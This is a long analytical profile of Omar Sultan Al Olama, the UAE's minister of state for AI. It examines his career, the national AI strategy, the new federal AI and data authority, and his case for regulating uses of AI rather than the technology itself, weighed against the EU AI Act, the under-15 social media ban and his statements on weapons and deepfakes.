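# Omar Sultan Al Olama, the UAE's Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, on governing AI

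## The minister, his office and the UAE's AI strategy

Omar Sultan Al Olama is the United Arab Emirates' Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications. He took on the AI portfolio in October 2017, when no other government had a minister for AI. He has since become a regular speaker on AI governance, the laws, standards and international agreements governments use to try to steer the technology. He holds that a government should adopt new AI early, restrict it step by step if harm appears, and regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology as a whole. He also speaks for a state that buys, builds and invests in AI on a large scale, so it is important to know which of the state's decisions are his.

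### From summit organiser to minister

Al Olama studied business rather than computing. He has a bachelor's degree in business administration and a diploma in project management, and he has worked in finance, telecommunications and government, according to his official biography, the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*. From 2014 he sat on the executive committee of the World Government Summit (now the World Governments Summit), an annual meeting of governments and companies in Dubai. Before his appointment as minister, he had also spent just over a year as deputy director of the government's Future Department, according to TahawulTech's *UAE appoints Omar Al Olama world's first minister AI* (2017). There he helped write long-range plans, including UAE Centennial 2071, which aims to make the UAE the best country in the world by 2071.

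Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced the new post in a series of tweets on 19 October 2017. Al Olama was one of eight new ministers, and MEED's *Sheikh Mohammed announces UAE government reshuffle* reports that he was understood to have led the drafting of the national AI strategy, which the government had launched that same week and which he would now carry out. Another new minister, Sara al-Amiri, also received a technology portfolio, as minister of state for advanced sciences.

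Early coverage focused on the novelty of the post and on his age, 27. GovInsider's *UAE appoints Minister for Artificial Intelligence* described his job as making the UAE the "world's most prepared country" for AI and listed the government's intended uses, such as reducing traffic accidents and running energy facilities better. It did not specify what powers came with the title.

Few governments followed quickly. Canada appointed a minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation in May 2025, and Kazakhstan set up a ministry of artificial intelligence and digital development that September, though the UAE's example may not have influenced either. Saudi Arabia gave the work to an agency, the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority. At a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, a moderator asked Al Olama whether being first gave him bragging rights. He replied that he was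 saddened, because "I expected by 2026 that every country will have a minister of AI", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Conversation* (2026). This was a quick answer to a joke, so it is only weak evidence of his views. Still, he seems to think a state should normally have a dedicated AI minister, whereas most governments have left AI to their ministries for science, industry or digital affairs.

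In July 2020 the government added digital economy and remote work to Al Olama's title. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces cabinet reshuffle* reports that Sheikh Mohammed made him director-general of the Prime Minister's Office in February 2023 "in addition to his current duties". World Economic Forum's *Omar Sultan Al Olama* lists a second 2023 post, director-general of the Dubai Crown Prince's Office. He is also vice chair of the World Governments Summit, chair of the Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy and deputy managing director of the Dubai Future Foundation. TIME put him on its first TIME100 AI list in 2023. The two 2023 posts probably matter more than these other roles or the TIME listing, because they placed him inside the administrations of the prime minister and Dubai's crown prince.

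Both profiles describe him, in nearly identical sentences, as "the driving force" behind the country's AI strategy. This description is one government text published twice, so it is weak evidence of how much of the strategy was his work.

### The 2031 strategy

The October 2017 plan was short. The government presented more of it at the summit in February 2018 and then expanded it into the *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*. The stated aim is to make the UAE one of the leading nations in AI by 2031. In the foreword he signed, Al Olama says "The UAE will build an AI economy, not wait for one," and rejects the idea that being prepared means passing laws in response to changes elsewhere.

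The strategy has eight objectives. The first seven are for the UAE to build a reputation as a destination for AI, deploy AI in priority sectors, support AI companies, use AI in government services, attract and train talent, bring in research, and supply data and infrastructure for a "test bed". The eighth is strong governance and effective regulation. The first priority sectors were energy, logistics and transport, tourism, healthcare and cybersecurity. The National Defence College (2026) summary of a lecture Al Olama gave there in February 2026 listed education instead of tourism, a change the strategy had allowed for.

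Governance comes last in the list, but the strategy ties it to the other items through pilot projects. Companies and ministries try out AI in these pilots, and the government tests its draft rules on them before promoting the rules abroad. Al Olama later publicly defended this order of using AI first and drawing rules from the experience.

The number most often attached to the strategy is AED 335 billion, about $91 billion. In the foreword, Al Olama presents it as extra growth that the plan could generate, and Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) still calls it the economic target. The strategy team took the national accounts industry by industry, estimated what the technology of the late 2010s could add to output if every industry automated as fully as it could, and arrived at a 26% rise, which implies a base of roughly AED 1.3 trillion.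 The calculation supports the figure only as a ceiling, because no economy automates that fully. The team also cited an estimate by the consultancy PwC of AED 353 billion by 2030, or 13.6% of GDP, but treated the closeness of the two figures as almost a coincidence, because PwC had worked from annual productivity growth. Another forecast the team quoted put all AI spending in the Middle East and Africa at about AED 420 million a year by 2021, roughly one eight-hundredth of the AED 335 billion.

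Later targets use other measures. In *UAE puts AI at the core of future economy*, the Gulf News editor Abdulla Rasheed gives a goal of 20% of GDP from AI by 2031, while the official biography gives one of doubling the digital economy's share of non-oil GDP within a decade. National accounts sort output by industry and have no line for AI. Anyone checking the 20% would first have to decide how much of a bank's or an oil company's output to attribute to AI, and that decision could determine whether the target is met.

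Adoption is easier to measure. In New Delhi, Al Olama cited a Microsoft report on AI diffusion that ranks the UAE first in the world. The ranking concerns how widely people use AI, so it is a real result for a strategy built on early adoption, but it doesn't show what people gain from AI or how much the government contributed to its adoption. In April 2026 the cabinet set a target of moving half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority*. Agentic AI systems carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Outsiders will be able to check in 2028 whether the government met the target if it publishes what it counts as a service and how much of the work an agent must do.

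### Training and talent

The strategy assigned Al Olama's office to train "a generation of AI-ready talent" through public courses, student programmes, training for officials and help for workers changing jobs. The team called the UAE already globally competitive because 22% of its graduates had studied AI-relevant subjects, against 16% in the United States. But the team's own table showed higher shares in Saudi Arabia (24%), India (31%), Oman (43%) and Tunisia (44%).

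Federal and local bodies now have chief AI officers. In September 2026, more than 50 chief AI officers and other government leaders made a five-day trip to the United States, the second such foreign visit. Al Bayan's *50 رئيساً تنفيذياً يستكشفون أحدث تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that the itinerary included Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, Databricks, the coding company Cognition and Stanford University. Al Olama said the trip was meant to turn knowledge into applications that serve each body's priorities and to deepen understanding of safe and responsible use. Most of the hosts sell systems that these officials may later buy, so while the visit was a good way to see what is available, it was a poor way to learn what goes wrong.

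The scale is larger at home, where a training programme launched in 2026 targets 80,000 federal employees, according to a headline that Gulf News ran beside Ata (2026), *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*. *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government*, a report in the newsletter Middle East AI News, describes a workshop for more than 300 officials from 50 federal entities. The workshop opened a 90-day push for every entity to choose, design and begin to introduce its own agentic service. These figures cover only people invited and deadlines set, so measuring results would require data such as error rates, waiting times or the share of trained staff who use the tools a year later.

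Sheikh Mohammed launched the National Program for Coders in July 2021 to train and attract 100,000 coders and establish 1,000 digital companies within five years, a term that ended in July 2026. Al Olama's official biography lists the programme among his initiatives but gives no count of coders or companies.

Al Olama sits on the advisory board of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a research university in Abu Dhabi. The September delegation's programme included the university's Institute of Foundation Models, which develops large AI models. His seat gives him a voice in the university's affairs, but it does not make the university's research or graduates an achievement of his office.

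### What a minister of state can decide

A minister of state in the UAE is a cabinet member who usually has no full ministry. Al Olama can put proposals to the cabinet, take part in its decisions, run his office's programmes and represent the country abroad, but he cannot make federal law by himself. An early profile, INSEAD's *H.E. Omar Sultan Al Olama*, defines the job as improving government performance by investing in AI tools and applying them in various sectors. The 2031 strategy assigns his office to broker partnerships and help other ministries use AI. These tasks depend on persuasion and the prime minister's backing, and do not include licensing AI developers or approving models.

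Al Olama shares responsibility even for AI policy. The cabinet approved the 50% target, and in April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed renamed an existing committee the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the president, chairs it. According to Middle East AI News, the council oversees federal performance and reviews policies and legislation across all federal entities, which puts it above Al Olama's office when ministries disagree.

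The UAE's money and computing power for AI are mostly in Abu Dhabi, whose ruler, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's president. In January 2024 the emirate created an Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which helps regulate AI and make AI policy there. Sheikh Mohamed appointed new members in February 2025, according to the law firm Akin's *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025). Abu Dhabi is also home to MGX, a state-backed fund that invests in AI, and G42, the technology group central to the country's data-centre plans. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and another of the president's brothers, has chaired both.

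A session that the president attended in November 2025 gives some idea of Al Olama's place among these people. According to *UAE President attends artificial intelligence session alongside ministers, officials* (2025), an account on Mohamed bin Zayed's website, Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak, chairman of Abu Dhabi's Executive Affairs Authority, gave the opening remarks on the leadership's vision for AI. Al Olama took part alongside the minister of education, the head of the Cybersecurity Council and the chief executives of MGX and G42. A guest list is weak evidence about power, but this one is consistent with the other evidence that he is the government's public voice on AI and leads its adoption in federal services, while others control the investment and the large deals for foreign chips.

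### The federal authority of June 2026

On 14 June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed announced a body that widens Al Olama's responsibilities. English-language reports call it either the Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data or the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority. Al Olama chairs it, and it answers directly to the cabinet, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*. It takes over the functions of his AI Office, the telecommunications regulator's digital government arm and the UAE Data Office.

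The government established the last of these, the Emirates Data Office, by decree-law in 2021 (UAE Legislation, *Federal Decree by Law of 2021 Establishing of the Emirates Data Office*, 2021). Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) lists its powers to investigate complaints, audit companies and impose fines under the country's personal data law. Yet the office never became fully operational, as Morgan Lewis point out, and the regulations needed to apply the data law, also passed in 2021, had still not appeared by June 2026. The telecommunications regulator remains in place and keeps its telecoms work. The announcement did not make clear which of the two bodies will oversee connected devices, where telecoms and data rules overlap.

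Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد يعتمد إنشاء الهيئة الاتحادية للذكاء الاصطناعي والبيانات* (2026) gives the longest list of the new authority's tasks. The authority will lead the AI strategy, manage government data and the platforms that hold it, design digital services, build partnerships abroad, and propose policies and legislation. It will also set standards for data and AI and ensure that federal entities comply with them, though the compliance clause does not mention private AI companies. The power to ensure compliance is a gain for the minister, whose office had previously worked by offering help.

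Al Olama loses little by the merger, since he chairs the body that absorbs his office and keeps his cabinet seat and full ministerial title. The transfer may also have been slow or partial, because three months after the announcement Al Bayan still named the AI Office as the organiser of the American trip.

The authority's power to bind anyone outside the federal government depends on its legal basis. When the UAE created a Federal Authority for Ambulance and Civil Defence in October 2025, also chaired by a minister, the president issued a decree-law that gave it legal personality and financial independence (UAE Legislation, *UAE President issues a Federal Decree Law establishing the Federal Authority*, 2025). The June announcement of the AI authority cited no such law. The Gulf law firm Al Tamimi & Company wrote in *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data* that the authority's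 practical significance would depend on whether it received powers to make rules, supervise and enforce, and on how it worked with the regulators of each emirate and free zone. Morgan Lewis reported that the market generally expected the authority to finish the missing data regulations, but thought it unclear whether that would happen quickly or whether AI and digital government would at first crowd out enforcement of the data law.

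## Regulating uses of AI rather than the technology

In October 2023 CNN's Eleni Giokos interviewed Al Olama on stage at the Dubai Assembly for Generative AI. He called the global discussion of AI governance "a non-starter". "You cannot govern AI," he said, but "we can govern the use cases". He objected to what the rules would apply to, not to having rules. In the same conversation, according to Dubai Future Foundation's *Forward-thinking governments are best positioned to lead the development of AI applications*, he urged countries to agree on AI governance sooner than they had on climate change.

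Use-case regulation means setting rules for particular applications of AI, such as medical diagnosis or weapons, rather than for the underlying technology. Al Olama's TIME essay *I Was the First AI Minister in History* (2024) describes a case in which two patients are critically ill and there are resources to treat only one. He would have the AI hand the decision to a human. A health authority could turn this into a rule for hospitals: software may summarise each patient's condition, but a doctor must make the choice and take responsibility for it. The rule would apply whichever model the hospital had bought. The hospital could use the same model to draft letters under no special rule, and the company that trained it would have no obligations to the health authority unless it also sold the triage software.

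He has mostly kept to this position. Al Bayan reported that in Geneva in July 2026 he called for a move from regulating technology to governing its effects. But in his essay for TIME, published three months after he said that nobody could govern AI, he also proposed a few universal laws for it. They are modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a machine to hurt people or let them come to harm. A law like that would apply to every use of AI, so it would regulate the technology itself.

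### The argument in five premises

Al Olama has never set out his argument in full. The version below is reconstructed from remarks he made between 2023 and 2026, and the order and most of the wording are not his.

1. AI is too general to govern as such.
2. Harm comes from particular uses of it.
3. Harm shows early enough for a government to add limits step by step.
4. Small states cannot dictate to large companies.
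5. Officials must understand a technology before they regulate it.

Therefore a government should adopt AI early, write its rules for uses, and tighten them if harm appears.

The first two premises support regulating uses. The other three support gradual restriction, which is a claim about timing, and a government could accept either claim without the other. Even if Al Olama is right that rules should apply to uses, it doesn't follow that they should come late. Medicines regulators, for example, approve a drug for particular uses before it goes on sale, and a health authority could treat triage software the same way.

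He made the case for gradual restriction most fully in New Delhi in February 2026. In the transcript that Digital Watch published, he said that no country gets technology rules right at the first attempt and that governments have had to revoke many of them. He said the UAE responds to a tool's bad effects with "gradual restriction rather than going from zero to 100". He added that "for countries of our size, we can't bully large companies", and that the UAE tries to keep its rules compatible with those of India, the United States and others. Gradual restriction is a sensible way to handle mistakes that are easy to reverse.

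The fifth premise was Al Olama's theme at Davos in January 2024, where he said that some of those involved were approaching AI "with ignorance" (GZERO Media, *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister*). Few people would disagree with the premise, but it applies to adoption as much as to regulation, because officials who don't understand a technology are also badly placed to decide that half the government should run on it. The people who understand AI best mostly work for the companies that sell it, and Al Olama seems comfortable with that. In September 2024 he told an audience of founders that "technocrats and bureaucrats like myself" would not determine AI's future (Combs, *Dubai's tech experts, not technocrats will decide AI's future, says minister*).

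The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Al Olama has himself denied for the worst cases. He wrote for TIME that governments "cannot afford to wait for an AI catastrophe to regulate it". He could reconcile the two positions by keeping gradual restriction for ordinary harms and setting rules in advance for grave ones. Similar reasoning may be behind his call in October 2026 for the major powers to agree on rules for AI in destructive systems, which Christou (2026) reports in *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms*. Rules for weapons would still regulate a use of AI rather than the technology itself. He has not said how he would distinguish grave harms from ordinary ones.

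That same month, according to Ibrahim (2026) in *Omar Al Olama*, he also said that AI must earn trust, through oversight matched to risk, before it gains wider powers to make decisions. This approach starts with limits and lifts them as AI earns trust, whereas gradual restriction allows freedom first and reduces it later. In the hospital, gradual restriction would let software choose between patients until errors came to light. Under the earned-trust approach, the doctor would stay in charge until the software's record was good enough to justify a change.

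### Printing presses and motor cars

Al Olama uses the Ottoman Empire's ban on the printing press to show the harm caution can do. *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (Hetzner, 2023) gives his fullest account. As Al Olama tells it, calligraphers asked Sultan Selim I to protect their jobs, and religious scholars warned of false copies of the Quran. The sultan's advisers proposed to ban the press, watch what it did to other societies and then reconsider. The ban lasted 200 years. Hetzner dates it to 1515. In an undated keynote for the business school IMD, Al Olama put the mistake in 1455 and blamed it on fears about religious texts.

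Neither date fits the story of a ban across the Middle East, because the Ottomans did not conquer Syria and Egypt until 1516 and 1517. There may have been no ban. The historian Kathryn Schwartz examined the evidence in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) and found little to support the story, which European writers had passed down. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul within about half a century of Gutenberg's invention, and Armenian and Greek printers followed. Muslims were late to print in Arabic script. Ibrahim Müteferrika opened a press for it in the 1720s with the sultan's permission, and he had published fewer than twenty titles when he died.

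If a ban had been the main obstacle, permission should have produced more books than that. Weak demand probably explains part of the delay. New Lines Magazine's *An Arab Renaissance in the Age of Print with Ahmed El Shamsy* links the spread of Arabic printing in the nineteenth century to new demand for Arabic texts that came with the rise of nationalism. If officials did hold Muslim printers back, they restricted one use of the press, printing books in Arabic script, and let other presses operate. They would have been regulating a use rather than the technology, so Al Olama's own example would show that a bad limit on a use can also do lasting damage.

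England is also an awkward comparison for him. The Crown regulated printing heavily and required licences for books until 1695, yet the trade grew. McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us* (2025) describes a study of those rules by Ali Ekber Cinar, a doctoral candidate in law. Cinar found that people needed both money and a direct connection to the technology to influence the rules, and that preventing monopoly and censorship required a broad range of participants. AI companies have the money and the connection, so a government that begins by engaging with them, as Al Olama recommends, would need to bring in others deliberately.

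His second comparison is more convincing. On 23 April 2025, he recalled how Britain had over-regulated its motor industry in the 1800s and described himself as "pro-regulation in ways that are necessary" (Abbas, 2025, *Minister cautions against over-regulating AI industry*). Two days earlier, he had told the Dubai AI Retreat that the UAE's ethos was "acceleration", but insisted that the country should not compromise regulation for the sake of innovation (Economy Middle East, *Dubai AI Week*).

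The British law he probably had in mind is the Locomotive Act of 1865. It limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and it required a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote it for steam traction engines, which damaged roads and frightened horses, about 20 years before Karl Benz patented his motor car in 1886. Parliament relaxed the flag rule in 1878, and in 1896 it exempted light vehicles from the old rules and let them travel at up to 14 miles an hour.

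So the Act applied to a class of machine, whatever its purpose, and later covered a machine that its drafters had never seen. A rule for AI models could fail in the same way. But Britain continued to regulate cars. From 1903 it required owners to register them and drivers to hold licences, and it later set safety standards that manufacturers had to meet. The lesson is that governments should revise rules about a technology as it changes, which is a weaker claim than saying they should have no such rules.

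### The approach in practice

Al Olama's example of gradual restriction is ChatGPT. In New Delhi he said that a European country had banned it, and that in the same month the UAE's cabinet decided to embrace it and get as many people as possible to use it. He did not name the country, but Italy fits. Its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, and let the service return four weeks later, after OpenAI had improved its privacy information and added an age check. The Italian regulator had EU law behind it, which the UAE does not, but it did win changes from a large company with a short restriction. Al Olama gave no example of a limit that the UAE had since placed on ChatGPT, so his example shows early adoption but not whether gradual restriction works.

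Government adoption of AI has been quick. Al Olama said in 2024 that the UAE had identified, assessed and appointed its chief AI officers in less than a month. By July 2026 Abu Dhabi had deployed Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 35,000 civil servants, according to a headline that appeared beside the MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East article *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'*.

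The main statement of principles from his office is a charter that it adopted on 30 July 2024 and that applies to every sector, as Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted AI Office Charter for Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* records. The text, UAE Government's *The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has twelve principles. They cover:

- human-machine ties, human oversight, human commitment and peaceful coexistence with AI
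- safety, algorithmic bias, data privacy and transparency
- governance and accountability, and compliance with treaties and laws
- technological excellence and public awareness

The charter is a self-described "guiding framework" that contains no penalties and names no body to enforce it. On safety, for example, the UAE "encourages" people to modify or remove risky systems. The last principle refers to laws that apply regardless of the charter, and the charter itself seems to bind nobody. A note from the law firm Pinsent Masons, *UAE launches AI charter with focus on human wellbeing*, accordingly advised businesses to evaluate whether the principles applied to them. The charter is also odd coming from the office of a minister who wants to govern use cases, because its principles cover AI in general and do not distinguish diagnosis from advertising.

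AI-assisted lawmaking could make it easier to add limits gradually, since that takes many amendments and AI could speed up the drafting. Al Olama said in Geneva that the UAE had launched the world's first AI-supported legislative system, to draft laws faster and better. But drafting is probably only one cause of delays like the long wait for the data law's regulations. This use of AI also deserves its own rules, for example on who checks the drafts and whether the public can see what the AI contributed.

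The cabinet's 50% target for agentic AI is harder to reconcile with his ideas. Gradual restriction works only if officials can still pull back when harm appears, which becomes difficult once an agency has redesigned its services around AI agents and reassigned its staff. A deadline also fits poorly with the idea that AI must earn trust before it gains power. A trust-based plan would let each service switch to AI agents once they had met a standard for errors and appeals, and some services might never qualify.

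According to Al Bayan, Al Olama told CNBC in October 2026 that the UAE would not put the brakes on AI and already had rules that were proactive but not restrictive. The charter fits that description, but the country's most prominent technology rule of 2026 does not.

### The ban on social media for under-15s

Cabinet Resolution No. 106 of 2026 bars children under 15 from creating, using or operating personal social media accounts, even with a parent's consent. Those aged 15 may have accounts with tighter controls, including limits on contact with strangers and on risky features such as open live streaming. Latham & Watkins' *UAE's Restrictions on Children's Access to Social Media* (2026) explains that platforms can no longer rely on users to state their own age and must verify it by means such as official identity documents or AI-based estimation. Platforms have until 30 June 2027 to comply,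 after which regulators can fine them or block them in whole or in part.

Four months before the cabinet issued the resolution, Al Olama, speaking in New Delhi, used social media as his example of how not to regulate. He said it had taken 15 years to reach the present debate, and now "the only answer is that we restrict". Governments should instead have added limits "slowly but continuously", he said, so that they never had to go to the extreme. The resolution imposed the kind of restriction he had said gradual limits would avoid. It doesn't show what Al Olama himself wanted, because the cabinet made the decision, and the minister of family and the head of the telecoms regulator presented it to the press. But he belongs to that cabinet, and the UAE also had those 15 years in which to add limits gradually.

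The regulator's head said the 12-month transition would allow "gradual compliance", according to The National's *UAE says protecting children must be at core of social media policies* (2026). But the cabinet fixed the final rule at the start and gave companies time to meet it, whereas Al Olama's method would begin with a mild rule and strengthen it only if it failed. The policy does include some gradual restriction, since the rules are lighter for 15-year-olds, and an earlier law on child digital safety had taken effect in January. For a 14-year-old with an account, the change is still close to going from no restriction to full restriction.

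Al Olama could fairly say that the ban bears out his warning that governments that do not add small limits early end up imposing large ones late. But this defence weakens the third premise. The UAE missed the moment for small steps on social media even though the harms built up slowly, in public, among millions of users, and AI moves faster. The ban also weakens the fourth premise, because Latham & Watkins see the power to block a service as a practical way to put pressure on platforms with no presence in the country. The government of a small, rich market can apparently exert a good deal of pressure on large companies when it wants to.

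### Models that are dangerous before anyone uses them

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The main objection to Al Olama's second premise is that such a model can be dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it. Suppose a company trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Defenders could use it to repair systems, and attackers could use it to break into them. If someone steals the model, or the company publishes it, a rule about approved uses does little, because attackers can use the model without seeking approval. The rule also would not cover an accident during testing. In October 2026, CNBC asked Al Olama about recent breaches at AI labs.

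Even honest users may not know enough about a model to find its faults. The hospital in the triage example can test the software on its own records, but it can't see how the developer trained the model or find out everything the model can do. The developer is much better placed to do both, so a law that puts every duty on the hospital makes the less informed party responsible for finding the faults.

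Timing is also a problem. In July 2026 the UN's independent scientific panel on AI warned that the technology was advancing faster than scientists could fully understand it or governments could regulate it, according to The National's *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN* (2026). If the panel is right, a government that waits to see harm will often regulate too late.

Much of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the best-known alternative to Al Olama's approach, also regulates uses of AI. It bans some practices and sets strict duties for AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, was close to Al Olama's position because it had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Lawmakers found that approach incomplete and added such duties during the negotiations.

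Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers of such models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. These duties apply whatever customers plan to do with the model. However, the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover the laboratory accident either.

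Al Olama has some good replies. In his essay for TIME, he complained about acts that take effect only years later, and the EU's duties for AI models did take effect almost three years after ChatGPT's release. A threshold based on computing power also becomes outdated as developers learn to build more capable models with less computation. A rule that a doctor, rather than an AI system, must choose between patients does not have this problem.

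His best reply, though, is probably that governments can divide the work. The United States, China and the EU have the developers, the technical staff or the market size to examine models. The UAE can't make a Californian company open its model for inspection, but it can tell its own hospitals, banks and ministries what they may do with it. Regulating uses would then be a reasonable policy for a country that imports most of its AI. But he would have to give up the claim that nobody can govern AI, because the UAE would depend on other governments to do it.

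The division of labour works less well for models the UAE produces itself. Developers there have built Jais, an Arabic-English language model, and the Abu Dhabi group G42 has launched one for Hindi. The UAE is the home government for these models, so it could require safety tests before G42 releases one, and it would not have to bully any foreign company to do so.

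## Which dangers he takes seriously and who should answer for them

Al Olama has spoken about several dangers: autonomous weapons, deepfakes and other misinformation, job losses, officials who deploy systems they don't understand, and AI that gets out of human control. He asks the most of other governments on weapons. For the other dangers, he relies mostly on training, light rules and, since October 2026, a demand that AI companies answer for what they build.

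### How his warnings changed

When he took office in 2017, Al Olama doubted that AI would do harm soon. That was reasonable at the time, because AI systems could translate text and recognise faces but could not write a working program or operate a computer by themselves.

By October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, Al Olama was worried that AI regulation would take too long. *'Big catastrophe' looms if it takes too long to regulate AI* (Cabral, 2023) reports his remarks at the Dubai Assembly for Generative AI. He described AI's power as "unlike anything we've seen before" and said that people who were ahead of both the industry and the regulators could do widespread damage. He asked, "Can we wait 20 years to govern AI?" and answered that it would be too late.

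Seven weeks later, at a Fortune forum in Abu Dhabi, he warned that governments risk grave and lasting consequences if they over-regulate AI, Hetzner reported. The two warnings are compatible, because a rule can be both early and light. But he seems to have thought harder about over-regulation, which he illustrated with the detailed story of the Ottoman printing ban. His warning of catastrophe didn't specify a weapon, a victim or a chain of events.

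In October 2024 he told a World Economic Forum event that AI needed boundaries. According to The National (2024), he called for proactive regulation because AI was developing quickly and affected national and international security. On how to achieve this, he said that decision-makers who are aware of what is happening will decide well. Awareness may help an official choose a boundary, but someone still has to define it.

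He came closer to that in September 2026 at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. In a conversation with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, he set out his red lines for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *UAE minister*. A red line is a limit that a government fixes in advance, so it suits grave harms much better than gradual restriction does. Salesforce published a recording of the session, which has the exact wording for anyone who wants to hold him to these limits.

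### Autonomous weapons

According to Christou, Al Olama called on 14 October 2026 for a united global strategy on AI in weapon systems and said the major powers had to agree on rules. The report's headline quotes the phrase "minimise catastrophes", which suggests he expects rules to reduce the damage rather than prevent all of it.

Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, had already raised a related worry. He told a summit in Geneva in March 2025 that the world must keep AI weapons out of the wrong hands, according to The National (2025). Keeping weapons from terrorists would not deal with everything Al Olama described, because a disciplined army can still lose control of an autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier.

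Within weeks of his call, governments met in Geneva in mid-November to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. Asharq Al-Awsat's *أميركا وروسيا لمعارضة محادثات الحد من الأسلحة ذاتية التشغيل* (2026) reported beforehand that the United States and Russia were likely to oppose negotiations, and that armies were already using semi-autonomous weapons with AI in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The governments committed to developing regulations by 2028. Russian opposition had weakened the text, and rights groups had wanted more, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

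Al Olama is right that rules without the major powers would leave out many of the most dangerous weapons. But if everyone waits for those powers to agree, any one of them can block everyone else. Other governments have sometimes gone ahead without them. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines has more than 160 parties, although the United States, Russia and China never joined, and nor did the UAE.

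The UAE also makes weapons through EDGE, a state-owned defence group in Abu Dhabi that produces drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving at a target. Sudan's government accuses the UAE of arming the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces in the country's civil war, which the UAE denies. The UAE could strengthen Al Olama's case without waiting for anyone else by publishing a rule that a person must approve every strike by the weapons EDGE sells. Such a rule would be in line with his view that a human should make triage decisions.

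### Deepfakes, jobs and ignorance

Al Olama discussed deepfakes, among other risks, at GITEX, a technology fair in Dubai, in October 2025, according to the write-up *Build bridges, not walls*. Deepfakes are realistic fake recordings or pictures made with AI. The UAE's National Program for Artificial Intelligence had published a guide in 2021 to help the public recognise them.

Education is a limited defence against a good fake. In early 2020, fraudsters cloned a company director's voice and persuaded a branch manager in Hong Kong to transfer $35 million. The trick worked because the manager knew the director's voice. Emirati investigators had to ask the United States to help trace part of the money.

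Under the UAE's 2021 law on rumours and cybercrimes, anyone who alters a recording or picture to defame someone can be jailed or fined up to AED 500,000. The offence is the same whichever software the person used, so the law regulates a use, in Al Olama's sense. But it also makes spreading false news a crime, and human rights groups object that officials can use it against their critics. If the government wants people to trust its campaign against misinformation, it would do well to separate the two offences.

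He appears to worry more about protecting old jobs than about losing them, and he uses the calligraphers in his printing-press story to warn against doing so. His remedy is retraining, a task the 2031 strategy gave his office.

This view may be easier to hold in the UAE than elsewhere. Almost nine in ten residents are foreigners, and most working migrants need a job to keep their visas. Since 2023 a compulsory insurance scheme has paid people who lose their jobs 60% of their basic salary for up to three months. After that, an accountant replaced by an AI agent may have to go home to Kerala or Manila, where her family and another government bear the cost of her unemployment. Low unemployment in Dubai would therefore be poor evidence that AI does little harm to workers.

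Al Olama's oldest practical concern is probably ignorance about AI. Discussing AI in defence ahead of an arms fair, he said that if people deploy systems without understanding them, "you will always have black swan events", meaning rare and damaging surprises. The National reports that he called local expertise the main challenge and wanted to build it in every part of government. Training prevents some accidents, such as a clerk relying on a tool for a decision it wasn't meant to make. But it would not have prevented the most striking AI accidents of 2026, which happened at companies whose staff understand these systems as well as anyone.

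### The CNBC interview

Al Olama commented on those companies in an interview with CNBC in October 2026. The newspaper Al Bayan paraphrased his answers in Arabic on 8 October, so the views below are his in the newspaper's wording.

Al Olama said that governments tend to swing between too much optimism and too much pessimism about AI, and that the global discussion had taken a dangerous turn towards pessimism. He described the UAE as cautiously optimistic. It recognised risks but would not ask companies to stop making progress, and he thought obstructing innovation was entirely the wrong way to handle AI.

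CNBC then raised the recent leaks and breaches at AI laboratories. He replied that people were greatly exaggerating what AI systems can do and how much effect they have. He said risks existed but ruled out doom scenarios.

Al Olama objected to technology companies calling themselves "labs". He said the word wrongly suggests non-profit institutions that work for the public good and carry no responsibility, when the companies are businesses seeking revenue. He concluded that the real question was how to hold them accountable, not whether the technology is dangerous. He also said the UAE was the only country with precise rules that keep AI from getting out of control or spreading misinformation, and that establish accountability where necessary.

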